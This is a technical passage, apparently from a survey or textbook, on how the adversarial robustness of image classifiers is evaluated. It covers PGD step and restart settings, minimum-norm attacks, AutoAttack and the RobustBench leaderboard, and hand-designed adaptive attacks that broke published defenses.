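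In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reran the defense's own evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack of their own for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Their plots show a bumpier loss surface around the images, on which gradient descent needed more steps but still found adversarial examples.

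The 27.9% and the 0.6% belong to different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the break but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from models that had not been released. Evaluators spend a lot of time rebuilding defenses when models and code are missing. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 study of nine defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than attacking them.

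Mosbach and colleagues compared attack settings on the same networks. They also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two related methods that need less computation and act on the logits without any adversarial examples in training. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits at an l∞ budget of 76.5 levels out of 255 (0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale).

| Network | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
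|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The default settings are weak partly because their steps can't cover the whole budget. Forty steps of 2.55 move a pixel by at most 102 levels, but the budget is 153 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge can't reach the other. The CIFAR-10 defaults in the same study have the same problem, since 10 steps of 2 move a pixel by at most 20 levels and the budget is 32 wide. The second column changes both the step size and the number of steps, so we can't tell which mattered more. Mosbach and colleagues recommend an exhaustive search over both.

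Restarts matter when only a few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If a single run succeeds with probability q, at least one of r independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.001, 100 restarts find an adversarial example about 10% of the time and 10,000 restarts almost always do. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual images and found some images where the attack worked only from a good starting point. At 200 steps each, 10,000 restarts take 2 million gradient steps per image, so few evaluations use that many.

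SPSA, a different kind of attack, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. It did not expose the problem either, leaving the logit-squeezed network at 54.1% with one run.

ALP held up better than related methods that need less computation. On digits, it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack even without adversarial training. But on a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

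Evaluators often judge that an attack has converged when its loss stops rising. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used this test on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and concluded that 20 PGD steps were about enough. A flat loss curve shows only that the search has stopped improving from its current starting point. The curve would also be flat for a run stuck on a bump in the loss surface of a logit-paired network, so a convergence check needs new starting points as well as more steps.

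Durgule also compared the loss curves of two networks, one adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Their average losses after 20 steps were similar (0.388 and 0.440), but accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 8.35% for one and 68.24% for the other. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. But the curves came from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%, so they should be similar. The experiment is better evidence that results at one budget don't carry over to another.

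### Targeted and untargeted goals

A defense that has faced only targeted attacks has passed an easier test, because forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error. Engstrom and colleagues make this point about adversarial logit pairing (ALP), for which Kannan and colleagues claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. The released ImageNet model kept 0.1% accuracy under an untargeted attack.

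The choice of target also changes the result. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average l2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. Testing this network with random targets would therefore overestimate the change an untargeted attacker needs by about a factor of two.

Target labels are also useful in an untargeted attack, because each one sends the search in a different direction. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels and count any misclassification as a success.

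### Minimum-norm attacks and the accuracy curve

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, because the evaluator sets ε in advance. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It returns a distance d(x) for each image, from which an evaluator can calculate accuracy at every budget:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x) > \epsilon\right]$$

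Suppose a test set D has five images. The network misclassifies one without any change (distance 0), and the smallest changes that fool it on the others are 3, 6, 10 and 20 levels. Accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 4, 40% at 8, 20% at 16 and 0% from 20 up.

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget starts at clean accuracy and should fall to zero as the budget grows. If it levels off above zero, the attack fails even with an unlimited budget, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. If the attack misses the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input x, the measured distance d(x) is too large, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one.

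Rounding matters when perturbations are small. Attacks compute fractional pixel values, and an adversarial example can stop working once these are rounded to the whole numbers that image files store. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before counting it as a success, and when rounding broke an example, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. An evaluation that skips this step could count examples that fail once saved as image files. Even with rounding, their l∞ attack on ImageNet could force any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

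Two networks' curves can cross, so their ranking depends on the budget at which the evaluator compares them. Scionis and colleagues ranked 30 defenses at a range of budgets. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places, and under l∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. Crossings beyond the usual benchmark budget seem to be rare under l∞, where they found only one pair that crossed.

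### Testing the attack

*AttackBench* (2024) compared the strength of more than 100 attack implementations, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Very few outperformed all the others, and bugs kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

*AttackBench* compares each attack with the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. Plotting accuracy against perturbation budget for these smallest perturbations gives the lowest measured curve, called the attack frontier. The score is the area between a flat line at clean accuracy and the attack's curve, divided by the area between that line and the frontier. Both areas are measured up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. If the area is 9 under the flat line, 5 under the attack's curve and 4 under the frontier, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8.

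Scionis and colleagues used this score to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks, adding whichever attack raised the score most per query. They ran their combination with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image and compared it with AutoAttack at AutoAttack's own budgets on 13 held-out models. Their combination did at least as well on all 13 under l2 and on 10 under l1, but on only 5 under l∞, the distance for which AutoAttack's settings have been used most. The largest l2 gap was on an ImageNet model, which had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination.

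Extra queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries lies below a competing defense's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defense without running the remaining queries.

A score near 1 means only that an attack is close to the best in its pool. Scionis and colleagues include only white-box gradient attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that these attacks don't faithfully evaluate defenses that obfuscate gradients. Against such a defense, every attack in the pool could fail and still score well.

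*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes ways to detect failures in individual attack runs. It separates failures caused by the loss surface, such as obfuscated gradients, from failures of the search procedure. In one easily missed search failure, an attack may reach a wrong label at step 12, return to the correct label by step 20, and output the last point. The PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had this fault. The corresponding indicator is 1 for an image when the final point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, and 0 otherwise.

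*Indicators of Attack Failure* describes a related fault in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This does no harm in a direct attack, but it distorts transfer tests. The evaluator sends the target model the original image, even though an altered image that narrowly failed on the substitute model might have fooled the target.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack on planted adversarial examples. For each test image, the evaluator keeps the network's feature-extraction layers and replaces the last layer with a two-class one. The evaluator builds this layer from points sampled inside the budget and on its edge, so that some allowed change is certain to flip the answer. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network and counts how often it finds such a change.

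If random sampling within the budget finds the planted examples as often as the attack does, the task was too easy to tell a good attack from a bad one. If random sampling mostly fails and the attack also fails, the attack is too weak, because an adversarial example was definitely there. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since adversarial examples for the original network may be harder to find than the planted ones.

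## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

A poor choice of loss or step size can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020) noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could end up with inflated robustness figures. One remedy is AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to choose. Two are versions of a new method, Auto-PGD, with different losses, and the other two, FAB and Square Attack, already existed.

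### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, whether or not the loss is rising. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps, to explore the whole set of allowed perturbations, and shrinks them when progress stalls.

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, the full width of an l∞ budget (16 levels at ε = 8/255).
2. Take an ordinary projected gradient step to a point z, then move three quarters of the way there and add a quarter of the previous move. This carry-over is the momentum.
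3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there.
4. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from it.

For an l∞ budget, step 2 is

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right).$$

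The checkpoints get closer together during the run. In a 100-iteration run, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The evaluator sets only the number of iterations, and a longer run has a longer exploration phase.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best fixed-step version. Replacing cross-entropy with their new loss made a bigger difference, lowering Auto-PGD's average to 48.53%.

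### The DLR loss

A plain margin loss avoids the saturation that stalls cross-entropy, but its value still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble there too. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{Z_{\text{wrong}} - Z_{\text{correct}}}{Z_{\text{1st}} - Z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here Z_correct is the logit of the correct label, Z_wrong is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and Z_1st and Z_3rd are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the correct label's logit is 10 and the next two are 6 and 2, the loss is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If the designer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −400/800, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences. The rescaled network therefore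 has the same loss and the same gradient as the original at every image.

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and turns positive once it is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the best wrong logit with the logit of a chosen label t and replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest. Without the second change, if t had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size, so the loss would be stuck at −1 and have no gradient.

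One network in the comparison shows the effect of scale. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.30%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67% because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, while the targeted DLR version lowered it to 41.16%. The DLR loss doesn't help when the logits themselves stop responding to small changes in the image, as they do after rounding.

### FAB and Square Attack

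FAB is an earlier minimum-norm attack by Croce and Hein. At each iteration, it uses the gradients of the correct label's logit and a target label's logit to approximate the boundary between the two labels with a plane, then moves towards that plane while staying close to the original image. Finally, it checks whether the smallest change it found fits within ε. An untargeted version would need the gradients of all the logits at every iteration, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

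Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image and keeps the change if the network's scores move in the attacker's favour. Masked gradients therefore don't affect it, but it can still fail against a network that is hard to attack by random search.

AutoAttack runs the attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 iterations towards each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original image.
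3. FAB, 100 iterations towards each of the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves computing time and directly gives the worst case for each image. An image that survives every attack has been through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, at the budgets those papers claimed. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD to reach.

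The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 under each attack alone and under all four together.

| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
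| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| A replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one network in the table. The exception is the targeted DLR attack, which came within 12 points of the best attack on every network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best attack on one network. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the network's output jump. Square Attack did best there, a sign that the gradients were misleading the other three.

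Croce and Hein also tested nine robustness claims for randomized networks, taken from three papers. For these tests, they averaged 20 gradients at every step and left out FAB, because it stops at the decision boundary, where a new random draw can make the network classify the input correctly again. In seven of the nine cases, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the claimed figure. Evaluators now test randomized defenses with AutoAttack-rand, a variant that works the same way.

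### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) turned this kind of re-evaluation into a permanent leaderboard. Earlier attempts had problems. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, and RobustML relied on volunteers, who didn't submit attacks often enough.

RobustBench assumes an attacker with white-box access. The attacker's budget is l∞ 8/255 or l2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs, with 100 classes), and l∞ 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate ranking uses the average score on common corruptions such as blur and noise, with no attacker. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves. Designers must have a public paper and give the organizers their trained network, but they don't have to release it publicly. If they send only their own AutoAttack result, the organizers label the entry "unverified" and may remove it.

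RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier:

- **Zero gradients.** Against rounding and similar steps, an evaluator needs either gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or BPDA with a substitute function chosen for the defense. Croce and colleagues saw no way to standardize that choice.
- **Random choices.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy has no single meaning, and the noise makes standard attacks much weaker.
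- **An optimization loop at test time.** Some defenses adjust the image or the network before answering. Computing a gradient through the loop is very expensive or unreliable.

The exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. The exclusions also rule out whole categories of defense, including most purification defenses. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures to open entry and promised to lift the rules once there is a reliable standard test for these defenses.

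AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets the rules, so RobustBench also has a warning flag. AutoAttack raises it when Square Attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The k-Winners-Take-All defense prompted this flag. When the organizers gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the defense's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A "best known" column records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each entry, and the leaderboard currently ranks entries by that column.

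### Scores since 2020

As of April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 came from a 2024 study of how robustness scales with computing power. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The table shows how the best score rose, using current best-known figures.

| Published | Main ingredients | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
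| 2019 | Extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Extra images, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Extra images, stronger data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All six use some form of adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes recent records on CIFAR-10 to extra images and progress on ImageNet to larger models. Among CIFAR-10 leaderboard entries trained without extra or synthetic images, the best robust accuracy rose only from 57.14% at the end of 2020 to 58.09% in April 2026, so almost all of the rise in the overall record since 2020 has come with more data. The leading entry used 300 million images, 6,000 times the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

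*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top ImageNet entry as a Swin-L, a large transformer network, with an added component called MeanSparse. It has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy on 1,000 images for the one ImageNet network they tested at that budget. Singh, Croce and Hein contributed to the rise in 2023 with a training scheme that works on newer architectures.

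Bunzel also calculated that, on average, the CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 were 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the ImageNet entries were 8.5 points less accurate. In July 2026, he found no entry newer than 2024, so a defense from the past two years probably isn't on the leaderboard.

### How close AutoAttack comes to the truth

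For a few networks, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy can be compared with AutoAttack's upper bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a digit classifier, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack, and the proven lower bound is 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for the first network and 0.64 for the second. These networks are an easy case because their designers trained them to make such proofs possible.

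On adversarially trained networks with no unusual components, other attacks have lowered robust accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's result. The March 2021 entry drops from 66.58% to 66.56% when evaluators add a multi-targeted version of PGD, and the other entries tested this way drop by 0.13 percentage points or less. The attack combination of Scionis and colleagues showed that AutoAttack still has some room for improvement, especially under l2.

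AutoAttack is much less reliable when designers attach a new component to a robust network. In several such cases, RobustBench also lists the underlying network, so we can compare results with and without the component. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average, which flattens the network's response to small changes. The stable neural ODE block lets features settle towards a stable state, so small disturbances die out.

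| Component and network | Network alone, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on the March 2021 leader | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's ranking for that dataset. Each component seems to add 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under a better attack the combination is 0.4 to 2.4 points less robust than the plain network. The better attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with BPDA. The one on the neural ODE reused adversarial examples from the underlying network, the transfer test that Carlini and colleagues had recommended two years before the defense came out. The comparison isn't quite even, because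 the plain networks haven't been tested with the same extra attacks, but no evidence remains for the claimed gains.

The warning flag caught the neural ODE but missed all three MeanSparse entries. It fires when a gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks, so it doesn't fire if Square Attack also struggles with a flattened network. People who use the data can also miss the correction. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and so names the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

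### The argument over a fixed attack

MeanSparse illustrates the most common objection to AutoAttack, which is that everyone knows in advance which four attacks a defense will face. Even without any intent to cheat, a designer who tries many ideas and keeps those that raise the AutoAttack score will keep some that improve robustness and some that only hinder these four attacks. Croce and colleagues foresaw this "overadaptation" and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks, but this helps only with entries that someone attacks. They also point out that attacks can overfit. Researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two adversarially trained networks that the best ones differed by only 0.03 or 0.04 points on one of the networks.

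Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and never claimed that it could replace an adaptive attack, though some people use it that way. The RobustBench organizers went further on the leaderboard's early website, claiming that evaluators can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the rules restrict the kinds of model. On the evidence above, this is true for plain adversarially trained networks but false for some other models that the rules allow. Adaptive attacks take expert time, but a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack automates part of the work by searching for a suitable attack on each defense.

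Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about tiny pixel changes also apply to a leaderboard built on an 8/255 budget and 32 × 32 images. Croce and colleagues concede that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. They defend the benchmark partly because such robustness has uses outside security, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. This is a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a deployed classifier is safe. Image size also matters, since an l∞ attacker has 49 times as many colour values to change in a 224 × 224 photograph as in a CIFAR-10 image. The ImageNet leaders score lower than the CIFAR-10 leaders even though the attacker's budget is half as large.

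Researchers still use AutoAttack to evaluate new defenses that fall outside the leaderboard's rules. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network whose features behave like coupled oscillators that start from random states. They report that, without adversarial training, it reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack-rand, averaging over 20 draws. That is almost three points above the leaderboard's first place, although they warn that the two figures come from different protocols.

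Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack, and a transfer attack from an ordinary ResNet-50. The last two are weak checks here. A ResNet-50 has no oscillators, so its adversarial examples may not transfer. In the 2020 tests, Square Attack left one randomized network at 79.32% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack left it at 9.92%. Averaging over random draws deals with the randomness, but it can't correct a gradient that becomes misleading as it passes through the oscillators. Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 improves clean accuracy but sharply reduces robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness needs particular dynamics. The drop could also occur because the network's gradients are harder to follow at dimension 2 than at dimension 4. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an attack designed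 for the oscillators.

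## Adaptive attacks, designed by hand and by machine

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defense works, so each defense needs a new one. By 2020, most people who published defenses accepted this and tried to break their own work before publishing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined how well these self-evaluations had been done in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They broke all thirteen defenses they studied, which came from the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, without inventing a new attack technique.

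Three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive evaluation, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in their abstract that all thirteen had attempted one. They picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they reported on every defense they picked, including any that went badly for the attacker. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams replied and confirmed the results.

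### The steps of an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues worked through each defense in roughly the same order.

1. Read the paper for odd results, then read the code, because the two can differ. One defense, mixup inference, blends the input with other images before classifying it. Its paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, and the code showed that its designers had run the weaker one.
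2. Find the part that stops standard attacks. One classifier combined three networks and four scores for each label, but only one of the scores differed much between labels. Attacking that score alone cut accuracy to below 5%.
3. Choose a loss that matches the attacker's goal. One detector looked for images whose logits behaved unusually under random noise, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues moved each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image with another label, both with and without noise. The detector caught none of these.
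4. Maximize the loss, usually with PGD, using enough steps and restarts for the attack to converge. If the gradient is misleading, use an attack that needs only scores or labels.
5. Keep the attack simple, and add a component only when a simpler version has failed. When a simple attack fails, there are fewer possible reasons to check.

### A defense built to mislead gradients

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer, with the aim of making gradients useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version that keeps the largest 10%. For that version, the original evaluation reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an ordinary network and 50.0% with an adversarially trained one.

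They had used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and had transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But two copies trained from different random starts can differ greatly internally, and examples made on one often fail on the other.

When Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss went up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the top two logits along a random direction, over changes of at most 0.1%, and saw flat stretches separated by jumps. The gradient at an image describes only the flat stretch that the image is on.

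Their final attack estimated the slope over a much wider region, using finite differences. The usual form of that estimate is

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \left[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\right]$$

where each δ_j is random noise with standard deviation σ = 8/255 and M is 20,000. (The formula printed in their paper averages gradients instead, which doesn't fit their description.) Each direction counts in proportion to how much the loss rises along it, and averaging over thousands of directions smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

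The attack uses 20,000 evaluations per step and 2 million per image, 400 times as many per image as Square Attack uses in AutoAttack. This difference may be why the defense still had 18.50% robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

### A loss that rises without helping the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to resist their attacks. This defense trains a separate detector for each label and teaches it to reject adversarial examples made from images with other labels. In one version, the system chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers had written their own attack, which maximized the highest score among the detectors for the wrong labels.

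That loss can rise without any progress towards an error. Suppose the "cat" detector gives a picture of a cat a score of 5 and the "dog" detector gives the next highest score, 2. If the attack raises both scores by 4, the loss goes from 2 to 6 and the answer is still "cat". Even a perfect optimizer could use up the whole perturbation budget this way. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, so this loss was inconsistent.

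They replaced it with a loss aimed at one wrong label t at a time, where h_i is the score from detector i:

$$m_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

The attack raises m_t until it reaches a small margin κ, which makes t the highest-scoring label. It then raises h_t alone, so the system doesn't reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps towards each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own.

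In the other version, a separate classifier picks the label and only that label's detector decides whether to accept the image. The designers' attack raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong detector, even if the classifier hadn't picked that detector's label. Aiming at a single label throughout cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that their estimate was close, but acknowledged that no attack can prove it.

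### Recurring mistakes

The table covers seven of the defenses, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l∞ attacks.

| Defense | Budget | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack | Main weakness of the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients and transfer |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ) | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Only ten steps |
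| Error-correcting codes (many networks, each answering a yes/no question) | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss (a fixed target point for each label) | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Cross-entropy on extreme logits |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (drops random pixels, then reconstructs) | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | One random draw per step |
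| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Inconsistent loss |

Better attack settings alone were enough to break the ensemble diversity defense. Its designers had listed many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, so if one failed the others probably would too. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three runs per image to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This attack lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

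Many evaluators reused an "adaptive" attack from an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The ME-Net evaluation used BPDA, which suited the defense's reconstruction step, but computed each gradient from a single random choice of pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at every step cut ME-Net's accuracy from 50% to 32% with adversarial training and from 35% to 15% without it.

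Another team defended a network by compressing its input images with a Fourier-type transform, but tested the defense only on adversarial examples made on the network without the compression. The team claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 can be enough to alter which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the network together. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

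As with thermometer encoding, combining three of the thirteen defenses (k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training) with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was weak.

### Errors in code

Implementation errors can produce the same high accuracy as real robustness. The error-correcting defense passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. This was so numerically unstable that the gradients became useless. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. They cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy never reached zero.

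Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation bound of 0.031. They reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels, restarting the attack five times, and keeping any successful adversarial example found along the way.

In another case, a detector counted how many attack steps it took to change an image's label. Its designers had written their own version of PGD, which left out the sign operation. The step length therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy ranged from about 1 down to 0.00001 or less on images the network was confident about. At a budget of 0.1, their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss. This large gap prompted Tramèr and colleagues to read the code, and the designers said they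 had left out the sign operation on purpose.

The Sabre defense filters an image's frequencies and then reconstructs the image. It was accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

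Sabre's designers changed the defense three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version.

1. They added a component that the published paper hadn't described. This version contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below that of the baseline.
2. They changed the defense again. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy returned to 0%.
3. They reversed many of their changes and added further components. Carlini broke this version by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

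A reviewer who reads only the paper can't find bugs like these, but can notice the masking they cause. Small repairs also matter when comparing a defense's old and new scores. If a defense's code changes after every attack, it needs a full evaluation each time, because the previous attack may fail for a trivial reason.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defenses, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-designed attack broke the defense completely. Tramèr and colleagues also proposed an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, someone can build a fragile defense that stops it.

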